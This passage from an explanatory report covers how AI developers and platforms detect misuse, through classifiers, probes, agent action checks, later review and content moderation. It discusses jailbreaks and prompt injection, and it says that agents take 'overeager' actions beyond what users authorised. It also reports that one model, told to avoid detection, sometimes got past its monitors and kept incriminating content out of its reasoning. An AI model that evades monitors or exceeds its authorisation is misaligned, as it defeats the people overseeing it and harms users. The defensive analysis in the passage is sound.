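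The probe and the separate classifier tend to make different mistakes, so combining them works better than using either alone. In the final system, the probe screens every exchange as the model generates it. If its score is high enough, the separate classifier reads the exchange too, and the system combines their scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −4, the combined score is −0.15, so a confident classifier can cancel a probe's flag. A very confident probe can also outweigh a classifier with low confidence.

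The table compares the four versions. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets more than five of the eight forbidden questions answered in at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| Version | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack queries | Refusals on real traffic | Computing cost (older pair = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of prompt and answer classifiers | 0.01871 | 0.073% | 100 |
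| Exchange classifier | 0.00885 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade of exchange classifiers | 0.00878 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system with probe and combined score | 0.00505 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The drop in compute is the clearest result. If the older pair added about 24% to the compute needed to run the model, the final system needs 3.5% as much as that pair and so adds about 0.8%. This is consistent with the roughly 1% that Anthropic reports for Claude Opus 4.

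The reduction in refusals is smaller than Anthropic's announcement suggests. The company calls the 0.05% refusal rate an 87% drop, but that is relative to the 0.38% measured in 2025. Compared with the older pair in the table, the drop is about a third, and the final system refuses slightly more often than the cascade it replaced.

The evidence on vulnerabilities rests on very few cases. Attackers found 13 vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the older pair, and 2, 5 and 1 against the three newer versions. The newer versions' combined total was 8 in 993,000 queries, compared with about 19 expected at the older pair's rate. The exchange classifier, which all three newer versions share, therefore probably makes attacks harder. But the final system's single vulnerability doesn't show that it is safer than the cascade, because at the cascade's rate attackers would have found one or none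 in that many queries almost half the time.

The teams of attackers, their rewards and the models under attack also changed between versions. Finding a universal jailbreak may take more skill than most paid testers have. Experts outside the reward programme did find some universal jailbreaks against the two-stage cascade, using a lot of effort and automated tools.

### OpenAI, Google and open guard models

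OpenAI also uses a cascade, but its first stage sorts conversations by topic. For GPT-5.6, a fast classifier decides whether a message concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If so, a slower model, the "safety reasoner", compares the content with a detailed list of threats and blocks high-risk answers. Sending even harmless biology questions to the second stage uses more computing, but the system may be harder to evade, since an attacker has to hide the subject as well as the purpose.

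OpenAI tested the system on difficult conversations, some from real traffic and some synthetic.

| Share of harmful examples caught | Prompt | Answer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

The overall figure is higher than the figure for prompts or answers alone, so it presumably counts an example as caught when the system flags either one. If the two checks made unrelated mistakes, together they would catch about 99% of the biology examples and 95% of the cybersecurity ones. But in cybersecurity, adding the prompt check to the answer check raised the share caught by less than one percentage point. The two checks seem to miss largely the same cybersecurity examples, so a second check of the same kind adds little there.

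Outside testing was less reassuring than these figures. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing, often within hours, and the jailbroken model seemed to keep its abilities. The testers had help real attackers wouldn't have, including the exact policy and live information about which classifiers had flagged them. OpenAI worked to fix the reported jailbreaks, but the institute expected more testing to find similar ones. A user whose request GPT-5.6 wrongly blocks can retry it on a less capable model in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

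Google has put probes into its public Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* covers only checks on prompts, and shows that prompt length matters a great deal. In this table, Gemini 2.5 Flash is a full language model that classifies each prompt as an attack or not.

| | Simple averaging probe | Google's selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
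|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests wrongly flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attack requests missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attack requests in very long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks developed over several messages missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |

The simple probe averages its score over the entire prompt. If someone puts a 100-token attack request into 900,000 tokens of ordinary code, the request makes up about 0.01% of the average and barely affects the score. Google's selected probe averages over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest result, so the surrounding code can't dilute the request. But a long prompt contains many more harmless passages that can score highly by chance. One of the probes that used only the highest-scoring tokens flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

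The selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as the full language model. Google's cascade passes a prompt if the probe's score is below a low threshold, flags it if the score is above a high one, and sends it to the larger model only if the score falls in between. When choosing the thresholds, the researchers weighted false flags on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because attacks are rare. The cascade made slightly fewer weighted errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error overlap.

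Even the selected probe missed 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten to disguise them, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. The researchers say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the check.

A developer without its own safety team can use a guard model, a ready-made classifier with open weights. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard judges content against a policy the developer writes, so the developer can change the policy without retraining. Because it reads text, it can work alongside any model, including one rented from another company. Alibaba's PGuard needs access to activations, which a developer renting a model usually doesn't have.

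Gpt-oss-safeguard is flexible, but OpenAI warns that it can be slow and expensive, and that a classifier trained for one purpose may do better on complex risks. Based on its own use of a similar model, OpenAI recommends using smaller, faster classifiers to select the content that gpt-oss-safeguard checks. A small developer that wants this arrangement also has to find or train those classifiers.

### Checking what an agent reads

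An agent can receive a harmful instruction even when its user is honest. A web page, file or tool result may contain text written to take control of the agent, an attack known as prompt injection. For example, a page about water quality could include an instruction to send the water company's customer list to a stranger.

For its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic runs a probe over this material before the agent reads it. If the probe finds a likely attack, the system leaves the text in place and adds a warning telling the agent to distrust it and go back to what the user asked for. A false positive does little harm, because the agent can still use a harmless page that was flagged. But the agent also still reads real attacks, so another check has to examine what it does next.

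Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test these protections in 72 situations, ten times each. None of the 720 attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, the setting that runs the checks. But even without the checks, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the test can't show how much auto mode added.

The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more useful for judging a check. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with automatic review, a reduction of about two-thirds. The test did not include either company's own browser protections, and OpenAI has since released a new version of its automatic review.

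### Checking what an agent is about to do

Claude Code's other check judges actions before they run, also in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second rereads the same material and reasons step by step. Anthropic published error rates for both. "Overeager" actions go beyond what the user authorised, such as deleting shared files when asked to tidy up.

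| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Attempts to send out private data missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false positives, but it also approves some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

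A false positive rate of 0.4% would still be a nuisance if every block ended the task. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 harmless actions has only about a 13% chance of finishing without a block. So the system tells the agent why it blocked the action, and the agent usually finds another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system asks the user.

The check also applies when one agent gives work to another. The second agent treats its instructions as coming from the user, so a task the user never approved would look authorised. The classifier therefore examines the task before the first agent hands it over. When the second agent finishes, the classifier reviews its actions, in case something the agent read took control of it.

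#### Compared with asking the user

Before auto mode, Claude Code asked the user to approve risky actions. Anthropic found that users approve 97% of these requests. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked the same commands 89% of the time. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

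The testers worked in a test environment, where a deleted database would not harm them, and they might take more care with their own projects. But the gap is very large, and the high approval rate in normal use suggests that users have the same habit, so asking a person for approval dozens of times an hour is a weak check.

Data from real sessions also support this. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so part of the difference may come from the kind of work they were doing.

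Skilled attackers are a harder test. Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about the files and code repositories it was protecting, including whether a repository was public, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had never seen some of the attacks, so the improvement didn't come only from tuning the classifier to known ones.

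Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to systems in use. That advice fits the numbers if the person reviews a few important decisions instead of hundreds of routine ones.

#### Whether to read the agent's reasoning

Anthropic's action classifier ignores the agent's explanations, whereas OpenAI's monitor for GPT-6 Astra reads the agent's reasoning as well as its actions. Reasoning can reveal a harmful purpose behind an action that looks harmless. Anthropic regards the two approaches as complementary.

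However, the model's written reasoning may not reveal the purpose. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes got past the company's monitors. OpenAI had found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary text, and Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor in the company's other tests. OpenAI runs the monitor whenever customers use Astra with tools, and says this takes significant computing power.

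### What these checks cannot find out or enforce

More computing can't reveal facts that aren't in the exchange, such as whether the person asking for the water notice works for the water company. OpenAI and Anthropic verify some users who work in biology or cybersecurity, but requiring this of everyone who wants help with a public notice would be far too burdensome.

The developer also can't tell what a user will do with an answer. The user may delete a notice the model wrote, print it for a training exercise or post it from 20 accounts. A check on an agent's actions can cover some of this, but only when the agent does the posting. Someone can also split a harmful project into requests that each look innocent, and the developer can often detect this only by comparing conversations later.

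Finally, anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave out the prompt classifier, the probe and the exchange classifier, because they are software separate from the model. A hoaxer who runs the model at home won't add them, but a company that hosts it for customers can still add every check described here.

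## Reviewing conversations after the answer has been delivered

A developer that stores conversations can check them again hours or weeks later, reading each one alongside everything else the same user has asked.

### What a check gains by waiting

Some harms don't show in any single exchange. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic describes a Chinese studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. Over two weeks in April, Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages for more than 4,700 fake personas in conversations with at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions read like those of an ordinary companion app, and nothing in any one exchange revealed the deception. In another case, a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau asked for supplier lists, price requests and tender documents. Anthropic calls the individual requests mundane, but together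 they were part of an effort to get around European trade controls.

Weak evidence can add up quickly. Suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to a hoaxer, and hoaxers are three times as likely as other users to ask for a notice in a real company's style. One such request raises the probability that the user is a hoaxer to 3 in 100,000, far too low to act on. Ten independent signs of that strength multiply the odds by 3^10, or 59,049, which raises the probability to about 37%, high enough for someone to review the account. The signs must be independent, though. A contractor who drafts emergency notices for forty cities will make the same request forty times, and the repeats are evidence only of the contractor's job.

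A slower, more accurate model or a person can also do the later review. A thirty-second check would make a chatbot unusable if it delayed every answer, but it can run overnight on stored conversations.

The developer can then act against the whole account instead of blocking a single answer. Closing the dating studio's accounts cut off all its invented personas at once, while refusing one of its two million messages would have achieved almost nothing.

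### From a stored conversation to a ban

Automated systems search the stored conversations for signs of misuse, including patterns that a blocking check misses because it judges each exchange separately. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt in the hope that one will work. If each version had a 0.5% chance of working, an attacker who sent 500 would succeed at least once 92% of the time, but a search of the stored conversations would easily find that many nearly identical prompts.

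Investigators next group related flags. Anthropic found that one suspicious account shared internet proxies with a group of accounts the company had already banned. The account turned out to be a reseller's relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers, so anyone who treated it as one person would have blamed some customers for others' requests. Linking accounts can also mislead investigators. Anthropic connected nine accounts to a Russian team writing software for attack drones, but eight of the accounts had done only ordinary freelance work.

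A person may then read the flagged conversations. By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read the business conversations it retains under its new rules for Fable 5. A small group of approved reviewers can open those that the automated systems flag. A log records each time they do, and the reviewers cannot alter it.

One investigation began with requests that Anthropic's biology classifier had blocked in May 2026. The requests were for help with a grant application. The proposed research aimed to find and engineer mutations that enhance chikungunya, a virus that causes severe pain and fever, including mutations that help it spread and evade immunity. The application appeared to come from civilian researchers, but the work was to take place at a military institute, so Anthropic investigated further. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries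 where the company doesn't offer it.

Anthropic banned all the accounts it had linked to the platform and informed government authorities and the other AI companies affected. Anthropic and its partners also took down the relay networks that had hidden where the requests came from.

The last step is to improve the blocking check with what the reviewers have learned. Anthropic says it feeds its findings back into its safeguards, and it recently added classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development. When announcing Fable 5, the company also said stored conversations would help it find and reduce false positives.

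Later review is especially useful for finding what the blocking check missed. In the earlier example, reviewers would have to read roughly a million unflagged exchanges to find a harmful one. They are much more likely to find one in the other conversations of an account they already know is harmful. Those examples come from real attackers rather than hired testers, but only from attackers who got caught.

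### What a ban cannot undo

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two influence campaigns that had been running for some time when the company banned their ChatGPT accounts. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that OpenAI rated the campaigns 4 and 5 on a six-point severity scale and had never before reported a campaign it considered high-impact.

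The Russian campaign mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. Its operators set up a research centre there and hired local people, who apparently did not know whom they were working for. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the operators used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. Banning the accounts made new forgeries harder to produce but did not affect those already in circulation.

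A blocking check would have had little to detect in this case. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them creating campaign material. A progress report about a research centre is ordinary office writing. Yet these reports described the operation to investigators in the operators' own words, and *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) notes that they shed light on campaigns nobody had previously attributed to Russia. If ChatGPT had refused to write them, OpenAI might have learned much less.

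The Iranian campaign used seven fake journalists to pitch articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles published or republished under their names in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which attracted little attention.

It is hard to say how much the bans hurt either campaign. Much of the Russian centre's published work was original research by its human employees, and OpenAI says both operations closely resembled those from before AI. Publicity may do more damage than the loss of ChatGPT, because editors and employees can stop cooperating once they know who is behind a pitch or a job. But OpenAI did not name the outlets that had printed the Iranian articles, so their readers may never find out. According to an article from the Council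 on Foreign Relations, AI companies should publish threat reports as routinely as social media companies do, partly so that other companies can act on them.

#### How long the misuse ran

Anthropic's September report includes five cases of biological research that could support weapons development. The company does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. In the venom and toxin cases, it said the bans were for evading its regional restrictions, which is much easier to establish than what someone plans to do with a toxin.

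One researcher spent several weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers blocked this work on Anthropic's stronger models, leaving the researcher with two of its weakest, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, so Anthropic thinks the researcher gained little beyond clerical help. By contrast, the much stronger Opus 5 produced a complete grant application for a customer of the reseller's relay in about an hour. The application was about the genes that poxviruses use to evade the immune system, and the classifiers allowed it because the research focused on weakening a virus.

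The table gives the durations that the companies reported for these and other cases. Each duration covers either the whole activity or the part that investigators examined, so it may differ from the time it took to detect the activity.

| Case | Reported duration | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian fake journalists | Articles from July 2025 to October 2026 | Nearly 100 articles |
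| Bird flu research | Several weeks | Thousands of messages with weaker models |
| Hackers using a stolen key to an AI service | About three weeks | Attacks on further organisations |
| Dating apps | Two weeks examined | Conversations with at least 25,000 people |
| Poxvirus grant application | About an hour | A complete application |

Review within a day would have helped in most of these cases, but not with the grant application. Banning an account also doesn't remove software the user has already built. A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, dividing the work among many sessions to hide its purpose. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and had built a simulation toolkit that works without Claude.

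#### When the operator comes back

A banned user can open another account. The people behind the chikungunya platform returned within days and within weeks were developing it further through consumer subscriptions under new identities. They also programmed it to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that Alibaba was using to copy Claude's abilities, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group.

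If detection takes t days and the operator needs r days to return, repeated bans keep the operator out for this share of the time:

share of time locked out = r / (t + r)

Banning accounts mostly just inconveniences their operator unless the developer detects them quickly or makes them slow to replace. If detection takes three weeks and the operator needs three days to replace the account, the operator is locked out 12.5% of the time. Cutting detection to one day raises this to 75%. Leaving detection at three weeks but making replacement take 60 days, for example through identity checks, raises it to 74%.

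### The cost of keeping conversations

Conversations can be reviewed later only if they are stored, but many businesses have promised their customers that nobody else will store their data. Some of these businesses therefore have zero-retention agreements, under which the AI company does not keep prompts or answers after processing a request.

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for Fable 5, which took effect on 9 June 2026, conflicted with zero-retention agreements. A business could keep its zero-retention terms for less capable models but had to turn on retention wherever it used Fable 5. Consumer accounts were unaffected because Anthropic already kept their conversations. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that the rule led companies such as Microsoft to restrict internal use of the model.

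That headline overstates what Anthropic changed in September. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which includes models designated in November, still gives 30 days as the default minimum retention period. Eligible customers can temporarily use Fable 5 and its successors for internal business purposes without data retention while Anthropic introduces the arrangement in which customers store the data themselves. On Amazon's cloud, this option runs until 31 December 2026, according to HKU SPACE's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*. Blocking classifiers still run on this traffic.

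The case for retaining conversations is that some misuse can't be found any other way. Keeping them longer also helps. In the hoaxer example, someone who gives one sign a week leaves only four or five in a 30-day store. Four signs leave the probability below 0.1%, so this person would not attract attention. A 90-day store would hold at least twelve signs, enough to raise the probability to 84%.

Nearly all stored conversations belong to people who have done nothing wrong. They can include medical records, legal advice and unreleased financial results, which a thief could steal or a court could demand. Deleting data after 30 days limits this risk, but Anthropic keeps conversations longer if they are part of a safety investigation or the law requires it. A mistaken flag can therefore keep an innocent person's conversation in storage past 30 days.

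The companies have also published little evidence about how well the 30-day rule works. Apart from one case of copying a model's abilities, the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which the rule does not cover. The report does show how zero retention can help someone hide. The chikungunya platform used a zero-retention service to conceal its content, and its users kept reaching Claude through such services after the bans.

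#### Reviewing data that the developer cannot read

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a different arrangement in August. Automated systems compare related conversations in storage that the customer controls, or in OpenAI's storage, encrypted with keys only the customer holds. If they find a risk, OpenAI learns its type and severity but cannot read the conversations. The customer receives the full alert and can share the content to appeal. The exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for manual review because the law requires it to report them.

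This protects privacy much better, but no one at OpenAI reads the conversations. If the system mistakes a hospital's toxicology research for weapons work, OpenAI has to decide whether to restrict the hospital based on little more than a category and a severity score. The hospital may then have to hand over the confidential material that the arrangement was supposed to protect.

Under Anthropic's planned arrangement, flags go to the customer, whose staff review them. A bank is well placed to investigate a stolen password or a reckless employee and has good reason to do so. A reseller that makes money from forbidden requests lacks that incentive, so customer-run review works only if the developer vets its customers well.

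### When to review instead of blocking

The choice depends partly on how much harm is still preventable when the review takes place. Let P be the share of flags that are correct, H the harm from one harmful exchange, C the cost of wrongly blocking a user and R the cost of having a person review a flag. Let s be the share of the harm that later review can still prevent. If the reviewer makes no mistakes, the average benefit per flag is:

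blocking: P × H − (1 − P) × C

later review: P × s × H − R

Suppose a check has a precision of 1.8%, as in the earlier example, a wrong block costs a user $20, and a review costs $5. If review can still prevent 80% of the harm, it is the better choice when H is between about $350 and $4,100. Below that range neither response is worth its cost, and above it blocking is better. If review can prevent only 20% of the harm, it is never the best choice, whatever the value of H.

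Reviewing conversations after delivery works well for fake reviews, spam and invented dating profiles. One message does little damage, the pattern becomes visible before most of the harm is done, and a blocking check would refuse many harmless messages that look the same. Instructions for a nerve agent are different because the first complete answer may do nearly all the harm. The developer should block those even if it means many false positives, and use later review to find the person who asked.

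Checks on advanced biology are harder to place. One misused answer could do enormous harm, yet a classifier often can't tell that answer from help with a vaccine. Anthropic's biology classifier was built to keep novices away from known weapons, so it mostly didn't block the venom and toxin research. After finding those cases, the company concluded that it could safely offer its strongest biological capabilities only to users it had vetted. Vetting gives the blocking check information about the user that would otherwise emerge only after weeks of conversations.

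## Placing checks where content is posted and shared

A user banned from the model can still post whatever it has already produced. The platform where the content is posted can check it at upload, while it spreads, or after someone complains.

### Matching uploads against known material

The simplest check compares each upload with images that reviewers have already judged illegal. It uses a list of fingerprints, or hashes, which are short codes that software computes from the images, so platforms can share the list without circulating the images.

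An ordinary hash changes completely if a single pixel changes. Platforms therefore use perceptual hashes, which stay nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses a picture. In a basic version, software shrinks the picture to 8 by 8 squares and records whether each square is lighter or darker than average, which gives a code of 64 ones and zeros. Two pictures match if their codes differ in no more than a set number of places.

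Suppose the platform allows ten differences. If the codes of unrelated pictures were random, two of them would match about once in 100 million comparisons. But a list of a million fingerprints gives every upload a million chances to match, so about one harmless upload in 100 would match something. Allowing only five differences cuts this to about one upload in two million but lets more cropped and edited copies through. Real systems reduce false matches by using longer codes, such as the 256 ones and zeros in Meta's PDQ.

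However, fingerprint lists can't detect new images, and nearly every image an AI model generates is new. xAI was already using lists of known child abuse images when its chatbot Grok began producing sexualised pictures of real people in December 2025, according to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). Once someone has found an AI image, the platform can use matching to block further copies.

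### Classifying new material before publication

A classifier can score a picture or text that nobody has seen before. The platform runs it at upload, often with information about the account, and publishes, holds or blocks the item depending on the score.

Some facts are missing from the upload, though. A picture of a woman in a bikini may be her own holiday photo or a stranger's alteration of her work portrait, and the image alone may not show which. A classifier also can't tell from a post whether the tap water it describes is unsafe.

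The volume of uploads also means that even a small error rate produces many mistakes. If people upload 100 million items a day, a classifier that wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones makes about 500,000 mistakes a day. Meta's precision of about 90% on Facebook covers removals at every stage and does not measure how much harmful content its classifiers missed. A platform could block only the highest-scoring items and take milder action on the others.

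### Reading marks that show AI made something

Some AI developers mark what their models produce, and a platform can look for the mark at upload. One kind of mark is a signed statement stored in the file. For a picture, the generator computes a hash, notes which model made the picture, and signs both with a secret key. The platform recomputes the hash and checks the signature with the developer's public key. The signature is hard to forge, but anyone can lose it by accident, because a screenshot is a new file without the statement and many websites and apps discard such data when they re-encode a picture.

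The other kind is a watermark, a faint pattern in the picture itself. Suppose the generator slightly lightens or darkens 1,000 places according to a secret pattern. An unmarked picture agrees with the pattern in about 500 places by chance, so one that agrees in 700 is almost certainly marked. If someone crops and compresses the marked picture until it agrees in only 530 places, the evidence is much weaker. About 3% of unmarked pictures score at least that high, and a platform that accepted 530 as proof would wrongly identify them as AI-made.

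A missing mark is therefore only weak evidence that content wasn't made by AI. If 30% of uploaded pictures came from AI models and half of those still had a readable mark, a picture without one would still have an 18% chance of being AI-made. The people most likely to cause harm can also choose a generator that adds no mark, or run an open-weight model and delete its watermarking code. Short texts such as the hoax water notice are especially hard to watermark because they contain too few word choices to hold a reliable pattern.

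Even a perfect mark would show only where the content came from. The real water company may also have used a chatbot to write its notice, so a platform that blocked every marked notice could block genuine warnings. A mark is more useful as one input to a classifier, for example when a supposed news photograph carries an image generator's mark.

### Holding or slowing a suspicious item

A platform that is unsure about an item can hold it for a few minutes while a slower classifier or a person checks it. Delaying a genuine water notice by ten minutes does much less damage than mistakenly removing it and taking two days to restore it. But people can review only a small share of uploads. If the platform held 1% of 100 million daily uploads and each took one minute to review, it would need about 2,100 reviewers working eight-hour shifts every day. Most held items would have to go to a second classifier,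 as in the cascades that AI developers use.

The platform can instead publish the item but show it to fewer people (down-ranking) or slow its spread. The table compares these options with removal, using Schneider and Rizoiu's model of how posts trigger more posts. It uses their median figures for #climatescam tweets, under which one post leads to four in all. It assumes that responses fall in proportion to reach and that the platform treats every harmful response like the first post.

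| What the platform does | Expected posts in all | Posts prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.0 | 0% |
| Removes each post after 24 hours | 2.8 | 29% |
| Halves each post's reach after an hour | 2.8 | 31% |
| Cuts each post's reach by a fifth from the start | 2.5 | 38% |
| Removes each post after an hour | 2.1 | 47% |
| Halves each post's reach from the start | 1.6 | 60% |
| Spreads each post ten times more slowly and removes it after an hour | 1.6 | 61% |

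In this model, immediately cutting reach by a fifth prevents more posts than removing everything a day later. A platform can also set a lower threshold for this milder response. But these figures are calculations, and real users may search for a down-ranked post or share it privately. Down-ranking is also a poor response to a sexual deepfake, a realistic AI-made sexual image of a real person, because the person in it is harmed even if only a few hundred people see it.

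The author may also never learn that a platform down-ranked their post, and so be unable to object. The EU's Digital Services Act partly addresses this by requiring a platform that down-ranks a post to tell the author why.

### Removing an item after someone reports it

User reports can supply information that a classifier lacks. For example, a woman shown in an altered picture knows that she never agreed to it, and a water company knows that it never issued a fake notice. But a post in a private group may go unreported if all the members like it, and people can send false reports to silence a competitor or critic.

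The best evidence on the quality of reports comes from copyright. Keller and Leerssen, in *Facts and Where to Find Them*, describe a 2016 study by Jennifer Urban and colleagues of removal requests to Google's web search, which received more than 108 million in six months, most of them automated. In a sample of these requests, the researchers found that 28% made questionable legal claims. They also found that 4.2%, equivalent to about 4.5 million requests overall, plainly didn't match the material they targeted. In one mismatch, the musician Usher's representatives asked Google to remove a film of Edgar Allan Poe's *The Fall of the House of Usher*.

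These are errors in requests, so they don't show how often Google wrongly removed something. Some critics also disputed the researchers' legal judgments. But smaller companies told the researchers that they often removed material when unsure, to avoid being sued. The people affected rarely objected. Members of the Motion Picture Association of America reported 25,235,151 web addresses and received eight formal objections. Some people may have stayed silent because they knew they had no right to the film, but a platform can't treat few appeals as evidence of accuracy.

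Relying on reports also leaves victims to search for images of themselves. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites, most known for deepfake pornography or leaked pictures, for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked the names of 50 members to deepfake pornography. Of these, 46 were women, about one in six of the women in the Parliament. That count includes pages that only advertise image-altering tools and search entries for deleted pages. They found manipulated images of eight members, all women, still online. They argue that Europe's rules act too late and put the strongest duties on the largest platforms, while most of this material is on small sites, often based abroad.

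### What happened when Facebook removed vaccine misinformation

Broniatowski, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Facebook's Architecture Undermines Vaccine Misinformation Removal Efforts*, studied what happened after Facebook began removing false claims about vaccines in late 2020. They collected about a million posts written between November 2019 and February 2022 in 488 public pages and groups. They used data from before the policy to project how many posts and how much engagement to expect without it, then compared the projection with the actual numbers.

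| | Posts compared with projection | Engagement compared with projection |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-vaccine pages | −51% | −37% |
| Anti-vaccine groups | −63% | +52% |
| Pro-vaccine pages | −26% | −13% |
| Pro-vaccine groups | No clear change | Higher in August–October 2021 |

The drop on pro-vaccine pages suggests that Facebook removed many posts that supported vaccination. A classifier could easily make this mistake, because a doctor who rebuts a false claim usually repeats it. But the 26% drop is not a false-positive rate, because the researchers could not see Facebook's decisions and page owners may also have posted less.

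Engagement with anti-vaccine pages fell by 37% on average, but it returned to the projected range in several months of 2021. Anti-vaccine groups had fewer posts, but total engagement with those posts was higher than the researchers had projected. Part of that increase may be unrelated to the policy, since vaccines became available during the study and gave people more to argue about. The same may be true of posts about severe side effects, whose share on anti-vaccine pages rose by 314%. That increase was only 16% more than the increase in the corresponding topic on pro-vaccine pages.

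Broniatowski and colleagues think the audience sought out the content Facebook had removed. Administrators of anti-vaccine pages linked to one another's pages, so followers of a deleted page could find the next one. The share of posts with such links fell by 54% on average after the policy but returned to the projected level by June 2021. If this explanation is right, a platform would do better to act on a whole network of pages than on single posts.

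Down-ranking had a similar weakness. Facebook's feed reportedly gave less weight to posts that drew "angry", "haha" and "wow" reactions. After the removals began, the share of "like", "love", "care" and "sad" reactions rose by about 30% on anti-vaccine pages. Page owners may have learned to replace angry stories with sad ones, which the feed would show to more people.

### What removal deadlines can achieve

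Germany's Network Enforcement Act gave large platforms 24 hours after a complaint to remove obviously illegal content, and generally seven days for other illegal content. Platforms risked fines of up to €50 million, mainly for faulty complaint procedures rather than individual wrong decisions.

The platforms' reports that they removed 80% of illegal content within 24 hours do not show how much legal content they removed. Keller and Leerssen point out that a platform can also avoid difficult legal questions by forbidding more than the law does and removing posts under its own rules. The platform then records some of the removals prompted by a deadline as ordinary enforcement of its terms.

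France's Avia law would have imposed a similar 24-hour limit, with a criminal fine for each failure. The Constitutional Council struck down the deadline in June 2020, before it took effect. The Council reasoned that platforms would remove whatever users reported, legal or not, because they had so little time to decide and could be fined for the first failure.

The Digital Services Act replaced the German deadline with a general duty to act "expeditiously", as Truong and colleagues note. The largest platforms must also assess and reduce the risks their services create, or face fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission objects that Meta failed to assess and reduce the risk from scam advertisements, some of which used AI-made images of public figures. One remedy it suggests is verifying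 advertisers, which would give a check information about the poster before anyone sees the advertisement.

Since May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required platforms in the United States to remove a sexual image published without consent, including an AI-made one, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown or someone acting for them. Platforms must also make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies, which they can find with fingerprint matching. The United Kingdom also has a 48-hour rule for such images, according to Shultz and colleagues. In September, Ofcom (2026), the UK's online safety regulator, warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures that stop intimate images and deepfakes from spreading.

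The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI generators to mark their output in a form that software can detect, as far as this is technically feasible. The requirement began to apply in August 2026, and generators already on the market had until 2 December to comply. The requirement gives platforms more marks to check for at upload, but people can still remove them.

#### Why a deadline can lead to too many removals

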